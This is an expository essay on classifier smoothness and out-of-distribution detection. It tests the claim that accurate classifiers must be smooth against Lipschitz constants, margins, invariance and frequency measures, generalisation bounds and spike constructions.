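# Smoothness of classifiers and agreement on out-of-distribution inputs

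## The claim and the terms it depends on

A classifier is a function, learned from labelled examples, that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers cannot answer "none of these". For example, a network trained to read handwritten digits may call a picture of a shoe a "2" with full confidence (*From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, an interactive explainer by Google's PAIR research group, 2023). Novelty detection is the task of flagging inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes.

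One way to detect out-of-distribution inputs is to train several classifiers and treat an input as suspect when their labels differ. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022) build such a detector in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*. At one point they justify it by remarking, almost in passing, that "classifiers with good ID generalization need to be smooth". (Good ID, or in-distribution, generalisation means high accuracy on new inputs of the familiar kind.) Because of this smoothness, they expect such a classifier to treat unfamiliar inputs held back from training much as it treats the unfamiliar inputs used in training.

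The remark is necessary because training can shape a classifier's labels only on the current batch of inputs, while the detector has to work on inputs that arrive later. Without some reason for the labels to carry over, the classifiers might differ only on that batch. In the paper's example, a hospital adjusts its detector every week on that week's unlabelled X-rays, a few of them from patients with a new disease, and then uses the detector to find more such patients the following week.

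Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. A classifier that generalises well in distribution must be smooth.
2. A smooth classifier gives consistent predictions on seen and unseen inputs from the same new distribution.
3. So disagreement that training creates on one sample of novel inputs carries over to new ones, and a detector can use it to find them.

A classifier is smooth, roughly, if a small change in its input makes only a small change in its output. Step 3 is fairly safe if steps 1 and 2 hold. Suppose one classifier has learned to label the novel inputs "cat" and another to label them "dog", and each does so on 95% of fresh novel inputs. The two then disagree on at least 90% of those inputs.

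The argument depends mostly on steps 1 and 2. Step 1 is the claim that accurate classifiers must be smooth, so one accurate but rough classifier is enough to refute it as worded, although a weaker version ("accurate classifiers are usually smooth") might still serve. Step 2 concerns inputs about which the original labels contain no information. In an appendix, Țifrea and colleagues instead write that classifiers that stop training early, before they have fitted every label, are smooth and generalise well. In that version, early stopping causes both smoothness and accuracy, and neither has to imply the other. This would be enough for their method, which does stop early, but it is a much narrower claim than the one in the main text.

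### Three senses of "consistent"

The word "consistent" in step 2 is ambiguous. It can mean that one model gives the same label to two nearby inputs, such as a photograph and a very slightly brighter copy. It can also mean that one model treats two samples from the same distribution alike, for instance by labelling the same share of each "cat", or that two models give the same label to one input.

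None of these guarantees the others. For example, two models might classify images only as cats or dogs. During training, both also received a batch of ten fox photographs. Afterwards, they receive ten new ones that don't closely resemble any in the batch. A brighter copy of a photograph has every pixel value raised by one.

| How the two models label foxes | Photo and brighter copy | Batch and fresh foxes | Model 1 and model 2 |
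|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 labels the batch foxes and anything close to them "cat", and all other foxes "dog"; model 2 does the reverse | Same | Different | Different |
| Model 1 outputs "cat" if the first pixel has an even value and "dog" if it is odd; model 2 does the reverse | Different | Same (about half "cat" in each) | Different |
| Both models use one stored list: "cat" for the exact ten batch photos, "dog" for everything else | Different for the batch photos | Different | Same |

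The pixel rule in the middle row is very rough, yet it treats the two samples alike. If a model is fixed before anyone draws either sample, the law of large numbers makes its label shares nearly equal on any two large samples from the same distribution, whether or not the model is smooth. Consistency across samples is in doubt only because training has fitted the model to one of them. It is then a question about generalisation, though an unusual one because the labels are arbitrary.

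The first row casts doubt on step 2. Both models there are steady around every photograph, but what they learned on the batch doesn't extend to the fresh foxes because none of them lies close enough to it. Smoothness alone is therefore not enough, and the result also depends on how the data are distributed. The theorem in the appendix of Țifrea and colleagues assumes that the training data fall into tight clusters, and its guarantee covers points within a fixed distance of a cluster's centre. The guarantee helps with a fresh fox only if the fox lands in a cluster that already contains photographs from the batch.

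The detector works best when its models agree on familiar inputs and disagree on novel ones. An ensemble is a set of classifiers for the same task whose predictions are averaged or compared. In the simplest kind, the classifiers differ only in the random numbers from which training starts. Google PAIR write that such classifiers typically disagree on unfamiliar inputs, because generally nothing constrains a model's predictions away from its training data. Țifrea and colleagues found that the classifiers in these ensembles are often strikingly similar, so their method forces them to disagree. Both observations may be right for different data, but together they make it hard to predict how much two accurate models will differ.

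### Scores and labels

A neural network classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The score function consists of these real-valued outputs, either logits or probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest score. For example, logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so the label is "cat".

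The distinction between scores and labels matters for all three senses of consistency. A tiny change in the scores can flip the label when the top classes are nearly tied, while even a large change may leave it the same when they are far apart. Measuring smoothness on scores and counting changed labels may therefore lead to different conclusions about the same network.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

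An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Both terms are relative to a training set, so a photo of a truck is OOD for a classifier trained on photos of animals but ID for one trained on photos of vehicles.

Papers differ on how different the other distribution must be. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a paper that presents a benchmark for OOD detectors. They call a distribution OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for every δ between 0 and 1 and every positive ε, some region of input-label pairs holds more than δ of the new distribution's probability and less than ε of the reference's. This means the two distributions hardly overlap. A collection with 80% cats comes from a different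 distribution than a training set with 50% cats, but it is not OOD by this definition. Țifrea and colleagues use a looser rule in their appendix, counting as OOD any input whose probability density under the training distribution falls below some small threshold. By their rule, a very unusual photograph of a cat could be OOD even if it came from the same source as the training set.

Distributions can differ in two ways. In covariate shift, the appearance of the inputs changes but the classes stay the same, while in semantic shift a new class appears. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a system that sees familiar objects at night and one that sees a bicycle for the first time. The objects seen at night still have correct labels, which the classifier should predict. Every label available for the bicycle is wrong, so accuracy is meaningless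 there and we can only check whether the predictions are consistent. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution (ID) because the classifier should still label it "dog".

That is the majority view, though it does not suit every application. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, one may want a model to refuse any input that departs from its training data, including inputs whose appearance has changed.

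Researchers also grade OOD inputs by their distance from the training data. Near-OOD inputs share most of their features with it, and far-OOD inputs share few. Țifrea and colleagues create near-OOD data by splitting a dataset's classes in half. With CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, they train on the first five, which include cats and cars, and treat the other five, which include dogs and trucks, as novel. For far-OOD data, they pair CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a collection of house-number digits.

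Other papers define "near" and "far" differently. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, calls data "near" if they differ only in class and "far" if they also differ obviously in appearance. The later version still sorts by content for CIFAR-10, but ImageNet's thousand classes were too varied for that, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard to detect", and a finding that near-OOD inputs are harder to detect there is partly true by construction. The half-dataset split is the most relevant case for the argument about smoothness, because it puts novel inputs close to familiar ones that have different labels.

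### Three detection tasks

Novelty detection, anomaly detection and OOD detection overlap so much that many papers use the names interchangeably. In Yang and colleagues' definitions, anomaly detection flags any departure from a predefined normal, whether in appearance or in class, without distinguishing among the normal inputs. Novelty detection flags inputs that belong to no training category, usually so that someone can study them or teach them to the model later. OOD detection also flags inputs from new classes, but the system must still classify familiar inputs correctly.

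Not all papers follow this scheme. Another survey, *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), calls a zebra among horses an anomaly and a new breed of horse a novelty. Zhang and colleagues list "confusing terminologies" as one reason progress in the field is hard to track.

Țifrea and colleagues distinguish novelties from anomalies by rarity. Novelties come in groups, as when a contagious disease produces several similar X-rays in the same week. An anomaly is an isolated outlier that need not belong to any class. This difference matters for the present argument because step 2 concerns seen and unseen inputs from the same new distribution, and an anomaly has no similar earlier sample from which anything could carry over. They state that their method does not suit anomaly detection, since the unlabelled batch has to contain at least a few examples of each new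 class.

### Measuring a detector

A detector computes a detection score for each input and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. In an ensemble, the score might be the average difference between the members' probabilities. A lower threshold catches more novel inputs but raises more false alarms, so researchers usually report measures that do not depend on a hand-picked threshold.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a random novel input a higher score than a random familiar one. Suppose it gives five novel inputs the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five familiar inputs the scores 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The first four novel inputs each score higher than all five familiar ones, and the last scores higher than three. The novel input therefore has the higher score in 23 of the 25 possible pairs,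 so the AUROC is 0.92. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has an AUROC of 0.5.

TNR@95, the true-negative rate at 95% true positives, is a more practical measure. It is the share of familiar inputs that raise no false alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch at least 95% of the novel inputs. With only five novel inputs, catching four gives 80%, so the threshold has to drop below 0.3 to catch all five. Two familiar inputs, at 0.5 and 0.4, then raise false alarms and the other three do not, so TNR@95 is 0.60. The one low-scoring novel input lowers AUROC by 0.08 and TNR@95 by 0.40.

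The two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders. Țifrea and colleagues compared several existing detectors on house-number digits, with five digits familiar and five novel. Deep Prior Networks reached an AUROC of 0.87 and Outlier Exposure 0.85. But when set to detect 95% of novel digits, Deep Prior Networks left 19% of familiar digits unflagged, while Outlier Exposure left 52%. The second measure would matter more to a hospital with few doctors to check flagged cases.

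Papers differ on what counts as a "true positive". Țifrea and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues call the novel inputs positive, while *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) call the familiar ones positive. AUROC is the same either way, provided one also reverses the direction of the score, but the 95% figure changes. Under the second convention, the threshold must leave at least 95% of familiar inputs unflagged. In the example that means all five, so the threshold has to be at 0.5 or just above. The same detector on the same ten inputs then misses one of the five novel inputs, and its true-negative rate is 0.80 instead of 0.60.

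*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed the simplest detector in common use, which flags an input when the classifier's highest probability is low. Zhang and colleagues measured its AUROC on CIFAR-10 at 0.88 for near-OOD and 0.91 for far-OOD data, and on ImageNet at 0.76 and 0.85. When they also counted corrupted, restyled and resampled images of the known classes as in-distribution in the ImageNet test, the near-OOD figure fell to 0.61. Much of the detector's response seems to come from unfamiliar appearance, whether or not the class is new.

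## What it means for a classifier to be smooth

A classifier's label stays constant over a whole region of inputs and then jumps at the decision boundary, where two classes tie for the highest score. If we write "cat" as 0 and "dog" as 1, two images 0.001 apart on opposite sides of the boundary have labels that differ by 1. The ratio of label change to distance is then 1,000, and it grows without limit as the images get closer together. Accurate classifiers also have these jumps, because they need boundaries between classes.

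"Smooth" must therefore describe either the score function or the position of the boundary. A smooth score function does not guarantee a well-placed boundary, since even slowly changing scores may tie in the middle of a cluster of photographs. The argument of Țifrea and colleagues is about labels, so it depends on the boundary being in the right place, but most mathematical measures of smoothness describe scores.

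Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, call smoothness a "broad, vague, catch all term". One textbook definition is the number of times a function can be differentiated, but they consider it of little use for machine learning because it is so local. A curve can have derivatives of every order and still rise almost vertically. Five other measures are more common in work on classifiers.

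### The Lipschitz constant

Let f(x) be the list of logits for an input x, and let ‖ ‖ be ordinary Euclidean length. The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

If L is 4, moving an input by 0.1 moves the logits by at most 0.4. L is a worst-case measure over the whole input space, so one steep region can make it large even if that region contains only images no camera would produce and the logits change slowly everywhere else.

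There is an equivalent definition in terms of slopes. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of derivatives at x, with one row per class and one column per input value, so the entry Jᵢⱼ is ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. Its operator norm ‖J(x)‖₂ is the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny step away from x. As Scaman and Virmaux (2018) recall in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*,

L = sup ‖J(x)‖₂ over all inputs x,

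where "sup" means the maximum, or the value that the norms approach if none of them reaches it. L is thus the steepest slope anywhere.

### Slopes at data points

One can also measure slopes only where there are data. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, compute the operator norm at training inputs and report both the largest value and the average. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, use test inputs and a different norm, the Frobenius norm:

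‖J(x)‖_F = √(sum of all the squared entries Jᵢⱼ²).

The operator norm measures the effect of the worst direction at x, while the Frobenius norm reflects the average over directions. If we add random noise with small variance ε to every input value, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J(x)‖_F². Novak and colleagues average the Frobenius norm over test points, so their measure averages over both directions and test points.

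For images, a step in a chosen direction can change a classifier's score much more than a random step of the same length. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Suppose a score responds to only one direction in that space, with a slope of 1. A step of length 1 in that direction changes the score by 1, but a random step of the same length typically changes it by about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A network can therefore seem stable under random noise and still change its label when someone chooses the direction deliberately. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

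### Margins and the scaling of logits

The margin M(x) is the highest logit at x minus the second highest. Dividing it by the Lipschitz constant gives a distance within which the label cannot change:

r(x) = M(x) / (√2 · L).

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves a lower bound on how far an input must move before its label can change. For that to happen, another class's logit must reach the top one, so the gap between them must shrink by at least M(x). A step of length d moves the logit vector by at most L·d. The gap closes most efficiently when the top logit falls and the other rises by the same amount a, which shrinks the gap by 2a and moves the vector by √2·a. A step of length d therefore shrinks the gap by at most √2·L·d, so d must be at least M(x)/(√2·L).

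In the earlier example, the logits are 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". If L is 4, the radius is 2/(√2 × 4), or about 0.35. This radius applies in every direction around the input, so it is a worst-case measure at that point. The true distance to the boundary may be much greater, because the network is rarely at its steepest along the whole path.

Multiplying all the logits by 10 keeps the classes in the same order for every input, so the decision boundaries and labels stay the same. The Lipschitz constant rises from 4 to 40 and the margin from 2 to 20, so the radius is 20/(√2 × 40), still about 0.35.

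A raw Lipschitz constant contains no information about labels. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out that dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant produces a network with a constant of 1, the same accuracy and the same robustness. They also trained a network with a constant of at most 1 on small photographs from CIFAR-100 that they had randomly relabelled. It reached 99.96% accuracy, which requires a boundary that separates the photographs arbitrarily. Another of their networks with the same limit learned a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, an almost fractal curve.

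A raw margin also doesn't determine how far an input can move before the prediction changes. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that an ordinary network may have a much larger margin at some input than a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet lose it over a far shorter distance. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) similarly notes that training for larger logit margins doesn't necessarily move the decision boundary further from the data.

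Scaling may also explain why smoothness seems to make classifiers less accurate. Rosca and colleagues trained networks on "two moons", a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. The network fitted the data poorly with a Lipschitz limit of 1 and much better with a limit of 10. They attribute the poor fit to lost capacity. But dividing a classifier's logits by 10 reduces its constant from 10 to 1 without moving its boundary. Béthune and colleagues instead attribute such poor fits to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is lower when the correct class has a high probability and so favours large logits. After adjusting the loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a limit of 1. Their explanation seems to me at least as likely, though the two-moons experiment limited each layer separately, which is stricter than limiting the whole network and could account for part of the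 poor fit.

Ordinary training also changes the scale. Khromov and Singh found that the steepest slope at a small network's training points grew 63-fold during training. Cross-entropy may be partly responsible, since a network that already gets every training label right can lower this loss further by enlarging its logits. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because they saw similar growth with a squared-error loss. Whatever the cause, comparing the constants of two networks is misleading unless one also compares their margins.

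Scaling up the logits makes the probabilities steeper at the decision boundary and flatter nearly everywhere else. With two classes, the probability p of "cat" changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as the gap between the logits grows. This rate is 0.25 at a tie and 0.105 at the cat photograph, where the gap is 2. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the rate, still measured against the original gap, to 2.5 at the tie but lowers it to about 0.00000002 at the photograph. Novak and colleagues use the Jacobian of the probabilities in their measure because the logit version predicted test performance less well. A low average on their measure may therefore partly reflect confident predictions.

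### Counting labels and measuring frequencies

Neighbourhood invariance avoids scores altogether. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) propose it, under the name "local manifold smoothness", in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*. If pⱼ(x) is the share of inputs near x that receive label j, the measure is

μ(x) = the largest of the shares pⱼ(x).

One way to estimate a classifier's invariance is to make ten altered copies of an input and count the labels the classifier gives them. The alterations include erasing a random patch of an image, or translating a sentence into another language and back. If seven copies of a photograph are labeled "cat", two "dog" and one "frog", the invariance is 0.7, the share of the most common label. Averaging these values over a test set gives the overall estimate. The method doesn't need correct labels, so it also works on unfamiliar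 inputs.

Neighbourhood invariance is an average-case measure, so it easily misses rare failures. If 1% of the possible copies would receive a different label, all ten copies in a sample still agree about 90% of the time. An input can also get a perfect score of 1.0 with the wrong label, since the score depends only on whether the copies receive the same label.

Function frequency treats the classifier's output like a sound wave. A Fourier transform splits a signal into slow and fast oscillations, and a rough function has more of the fast ones. Computing the transform over all possible images is hopeless, so Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, look at straight lines between pairs of test images x₀ and x₁. Each point on a line is a blend,

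x_λ = (1 − λ)·x₀ + λ·x₁, with λ running from 0 to 1.

They typically take 50 to 100 evenly spaced blends per line and record the probability p of each class at each blend. The strength of frequency ω is then the magnitude of

P(ω) = Σₜ p(xₜ) · e^(−2πiωt),

where t numbers the blends. Their summary figure is the share of the total magnitude at frequencies above 0.05, meaning oscillations that repeat in fewer than 20 steps. It is an average over thousands of lines on CIFAR-10: 200 within each class and 200 between each pair of classes.

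Most of the blends look like double exposures, so this measure mainly describes the space between data points. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues treat lines within a class separately from lines between classes, because a line between classes has to cross a boundary. In one network they followed through training, the function became smoother within classes and rougher between them, so we can't call even a single network smooth or rough without saying where.

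The five measures also differ in how they respond when all logits are multiplied by 10:

| Measure | Where in input space | Worst case or average | Effect of multiplying logits by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant of the logits | Everywhere | Worst case | Ten times larger |
| Jacobian norm of the logits | At data points | Worst direction (operator norm) or average direction (Frobenius norm); often averaged over points | Ten times larger |
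| Margin divided by √2 times the Lipschitz constant | Around one data point, though L comes from the whole space | Worst case | None |
| Neighbourhood invariance | Altered copies of test inputs | Average | None |
| Function frequency of the probabilities | Lines between test images | Average | Usually higher on lines that cross a boundary |

### Computing a Lipschitz constant

The exact value of L is impractical to compute for most networks. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units are active, such a network is linear and its slope is easy to compute. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units, and L is the steepest slope among the combinations that some input produces.

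Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the network's size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026) show in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* that it stays hard for convex networks with one hidden layer, even though finding the minimum of a convex network is easy. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), even guaranteeing an estimate within any given factor is NP-hard for ReLU networks with three layers. These results concern the hardest cases, and a particular trained network may be easier. With no more than about five input values, one can search a fine grid.

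For larger networks, researchers use bounds. The usual upper bound multiplies the norms of the layers:

L ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖W₂‖₂ · … · ‖W_K‖₂,

where W₁ to W_K are the weight matrices. The bound holds because each layer stretches distances by at most its own norm and ReLU units never stretch them. It is usually far too high, since the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, let one layer triple horizontal distances and the next triple vertical ones, with each leaving the other direction alone. The product of their norms is 9, but together they only triple every distance, so the true constant is 3.

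The error grows with depth. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two input values, where a grid search gives nearly the true constant. With four layers, the product was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the grid search gave 17.1. Their refined bound, which treats layers in pairs, was 2,463 for the ten-layer network. For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product was 36 million and the refined bound was about 5 million. With a constant of 36 million, the radius formula guarantees the label only within a distance of 0.0000002, even for a margin of 10. That distance is far below the smallest change a digital image can record.

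Some networks have no such bound, because the product needs a finite constant for every layer and the attention layers in transformers generally lack one. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) notes this exception when it calls most deep networks Lipschitz continuous. Designers can also build the bound in from the start, as Béthune and colleagues did by using weight matrices that preserve lengths.

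Lower bounds are simpler. The largest slope in a sample of inputs is a lower bound, because no slope exceeds L. For a standard image classifier, ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, Khromov and Singh found that the upper and lower bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude.

They argue that the lower bound is much closer than the upper bound to the constant that matters in practice, the steepest slope on and near the data. In a two-dimensional test with three classes, the steepest slope at any training point was 136. Among a million points spread over the whole domain it was 144, while the upper bound was 389. The slopes peaked near the decision boundary, where some of the training points lay. For ResNet18, a smaller network, they blended the 1,000 ImageNet images with the steepest slopes, and the slopes at the blends were less than twice as large as those at ordinary training images.

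This is good evidence about the space between training images, but weaker evidence about a new class, whose images may not resemble any blend of the training images.

A lower bound on L also cannot guarantee a label. If the L in the radius formula is too small, the radius is too large, and inputs within it may have a different label. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) add noise around the training images and penalise the network wherever its output changes too fast. Their method has the same limitation because it checks only the noise they sample, so they describe the resulting robustness as "empirical rather than certified".

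### Smoothness depends on the distance

Every definition that uses a distance depends on how we measure that distance, including the units. If we store pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the same classifier has a Lipschitz constant 255 times smaller. Rosca and colleagues could improve the poor fit on two moons either by raising the limit to 10 or by stretching the data tenfold.

A more serious problem is that Euclidean distance between pixels poorly reflects differences in meaning. Rosca and colleagues call it "notorious for not being a meaningful distance metric for natural images". Suppose a blocky letter C is drawn in white strokes one pixel wide on black, with an upright 20 pixels tall and an arm of 10 pixels at the top and another at the bottom. Moving the letter one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels from black to white or back, a distance of √40, or about 6.3. Filling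 in the 18 black pixels between the ends of the arms turns the C into a blocky O, a distance of only √18, or about 4.2.

A classifier that tells these two letters apart must have a boundary somewhere between them, so less than 4.2 from the C. The guaranteed radius around the C can therefore never reach the shifted copy, even if the classifier labels that copy correctly. A radius of 6.3 would also force the C and the O to share a label. In pixel distance, more smoothness is thus not always better, and at the extreme a constant function is perfectly smooth and useless. (Some networks guard against this by also setting a minimum on how much distances may shrink, which makes them bi-Lipschitz.)

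Neighbourhood invariance uses a list of alterations, instead of pixel distance, to define which inputs are neighbours. The shifted C is a neighbour of the original C if the list includes small shifts, and the O is not unless the list includes an alteration that fills gaps. But someone has to choose the list, and a network that is stable when patches are missing may still be unstable under rotation.

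Rosca and colleagues would rather measure distance between features than between pixels. If h(x) stands for the features of x, they would ask for

‖f(h(x)) − f(h(y))‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(y)‖.

They suggest that images of cats lie close to images of dogs in a suitable feature space. They expect that the feature map h will have to be learned from data for each task, because designing it by hand does not scale. But if h is learned on cats and dogs, it may place novel inputs such as two foxes far apart, or place a fox exactly where a dog would be. Smoothness in those features guarantees similar scores only for the foxes that h puts close together.

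## Whether accurate classifiers must be smooth: the theory

Step 1 of the argument is that a classifier must be smooth to generalise well in distribution. Many theorems connect smoothness with accuracy, but most of them prove the converse, that a network will do well on new inputs from the same distribution if it fits its training data and is smooth enough. Step 1 requires smoothness to be necessary for accuracy, not just sufficient, and a simple construction shows that it isn't necessary.

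### Smoothness as a sufficient condition

The generalisation gap is a classifier's error rate on new inputs minus its error rate on the training inputs. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, prove an upper limit on the error that grows with the ratio of the Lipschitz constant to the margin. Without its constants, its logarithms and a small term for unlucky samples, the theorem is

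error on new inputs ≤ S(γ) + ‖X‖ · R / (γ · n).

S(γ) is the share of the n training inputs on which some other class scores within γ of the correct class or above it. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the training inputs' squared lengths. R is the product of the layer norms, which is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, times a correction factor of at least 1. With high probability, the inequality holds for all margins γ and all networks at once.

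Suppose there are 50,000 training inputs of length 1, so ‖X‖ is about 224. If a network gets all of them right by more than γ, and R is 10 times γ, the last term is 224 × 10 / 50,000, or about 0.045. If we generously treat the missing constants and logarithms as 1, the network should be wrong on at most 4.5% of new inputs. The theorem works because a function with gentle slopes cannot give nearby inputs very different scores, so it has little freedom to fit arbitrary labels by a wide margin. If it fits the real labels by such a margin, it is unlikely to have done so by luck.

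*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound based on the margin alone would be invalid, because scaling up the logits could make the bound arbitrarily small even for a network that generalises badly.

An upper limit of this kind cannot show that smoothness is necessary. If another network's R is 10,000 times γ, the last term is about 45 and the theorem limits the error rate to 4,500%. Every classifier meets that limit, so the network could be very accurate or very inaccurate. Real networks are often in this position. The layer norms of AlexNet multiply to 36 million, so even with a million training inputs of length 1, its margins would have to exceed 36,000 before the limit dropped below 100%.

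In learning theory, training error is guaranteed to be close to true error for every classifier in a class, whatever the data distribution, only if the class has finite capacity (roughly, flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels). But *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) stresses that this result is about the class from which training picks a model. It argues that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model that fits its data perfectly with its performance on new data. For example, a class that consists of one extremely rough classifier has the lowest possible capacity, and that classifier's training error is a good estimate of its true error.

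### Adding spikes to a correct classifier

We can test whether accuracy requires smoothness by taking a correct classifier and making it rough. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The score is +1 or −1 except close to the decision boundary, and every label is right. We then choose 1,000 intervals away from the boundary, each a millionth wide. Inside each interval, we change the score so that it moves to the opposite value at the midpoint and back again.

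The new labels can be wrong only inside these intervals, which together contain 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.001 of the inputs, so accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the score must change by 2 between the edge of an interval and its midpoint, half a millionth away, so the slope is at least 4 million. With intervals one billionth wide, the slope is at least 4 billion and accuracy falls by at most 0.0001 percentage points. By narrowing the intervals further, we can make the slope as large and the loss of accuracy as small as we like.

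Step 1 still fails if the scores are rescaled. Dividing them by 4 million reduces the Lipschitz constant to 1, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the ratio in the margin bound stays the same. A neural network can also represent such functions. Three ReLU units are enough for one triangular spike, so 3,000 extra units can produce all the spikes.

In d dimensions, the spikes are balls of some radius r. Each has a slope of 2/r over a volume of V·rᵈ, where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1. With inputs spread evenly over a region of volume 1, a spike adds

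(2/r) · V·rᵈ = 2V·rᵈ⁻¹

to the average slope. In one dimension V is 2, so each spike adds 4 however narrow it is, and 1,000 spikes add 4,000. In two dimensions each adds 2πr, which vanishes as r shrinks. A thousand discs of radius one millionth raise the steepest slope in a unit square to 2 million but the average slope by only about 0.006. Someone who measured slopes at a random sample of inputs would almost certainly miss them. The average squared slope behaves similarly from three dimensions up, where each spike adds 4V·rᵈ⁻². Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, mention an extreme case: a function can fit noisy data perfectly while its average squared slope is exponentially small.

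A classifier can be perfectly accurate and still have steep slopes on average. For example, its score could zigzag between 0.5 and 1.5 wherever the correct label is "cat", and between −0.5 and −1.5 wherever it is "dog". Every label would still be correct, but with a million zigzags as the input goes from 0 to 1, the average absolute slope would be about 2 million.

The zigzags have no effect on a measure that ignores scores. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) use one such measure, class stability, because rescaling the scores does not change it. Class stability is the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. But an accurate classifier with spikes can still have very low class stability. A classifier with a single boundary at 0.5 has an average distance of 0.25. If we space the 1,000 spikes evenly, no input is more than about 0.0005 from one,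 and the average distance falls to about 0.00025. The spikes make the average distance about a thousand times smaller while reducing accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Learning rules that fit noisy labels

Some learning rules with good theoretical guarantees produce spikes on their own when some of the training labels are wrong. This counts against a reply that a defender of step 1 could make, that training never finds such functions.

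A rule interpolates if it reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. For a cat photograph mislabelled "dog", an interpolating rule must output "dog", and to predict well it must output "cat" a short distance away. Benign overfitting occurs when such a rule still approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grow.

The simplest interpolating rule copies the label of the nearest training input. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) recall Cover and Hart's (1967) classical result that, in the limit of unlimited data, this rule's error rate is at most twice the lowest possible. If random mistakes affect 10% of the labels, even a perfect rule disagrees with 10% of new labels. The nearest-neighbour rule disagrees when exactly one of the two labels, the neighbour's or the new input's, is a mistake, which happens 2 × 0.1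 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. The overfitting does only moderate harm because mislabelled inputs determine the labels in neighbourhoods no larger than those of correctly labelled inputs.

Belkin and colleagues studied nearest-neighbour and kernel rules that shrink these neighbourhoods. These rules average the labels of many neighbours, with weights that become infinite as the distance goes to zero, so they still reproduce each training label exactly. Suppose the weight is 1/distance², and nine correctly labelled cat photographs lie about one unit from a cat photograph mislabelled "dog". At a distance s from the mislabelled photograph, its weight is 1/s² and the other nine have a total weight of about 9, so the rule outputs "dog" only where s is below about 1/3. With 99 correctly labelled photographs, the limit is about 0.1. In ten dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 has one ten-billionth of the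 volume of a ball of radius 1. *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025, revised 2026) reports that rules of this type can approach the lowest possible error at the best achievable rate.

Haas and colleagues (2023) obtained a similar effect by adding a narrow spike to a smooth kernel and shrinking the spike as the amount of data grows. Park and colleagues describe the smooth part as behaving like ridge regression, a standard method that penalises complicated fits and so ignores much of the noise. The spikes then correct the fit at the training inputs. Haas and colleagues applied this to neural networks by adding high-frequency changes to the activation function. Their guarantees are for kernels that correspond to infinitely wide networks, and they studied the training of finite networks only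 by experiment.

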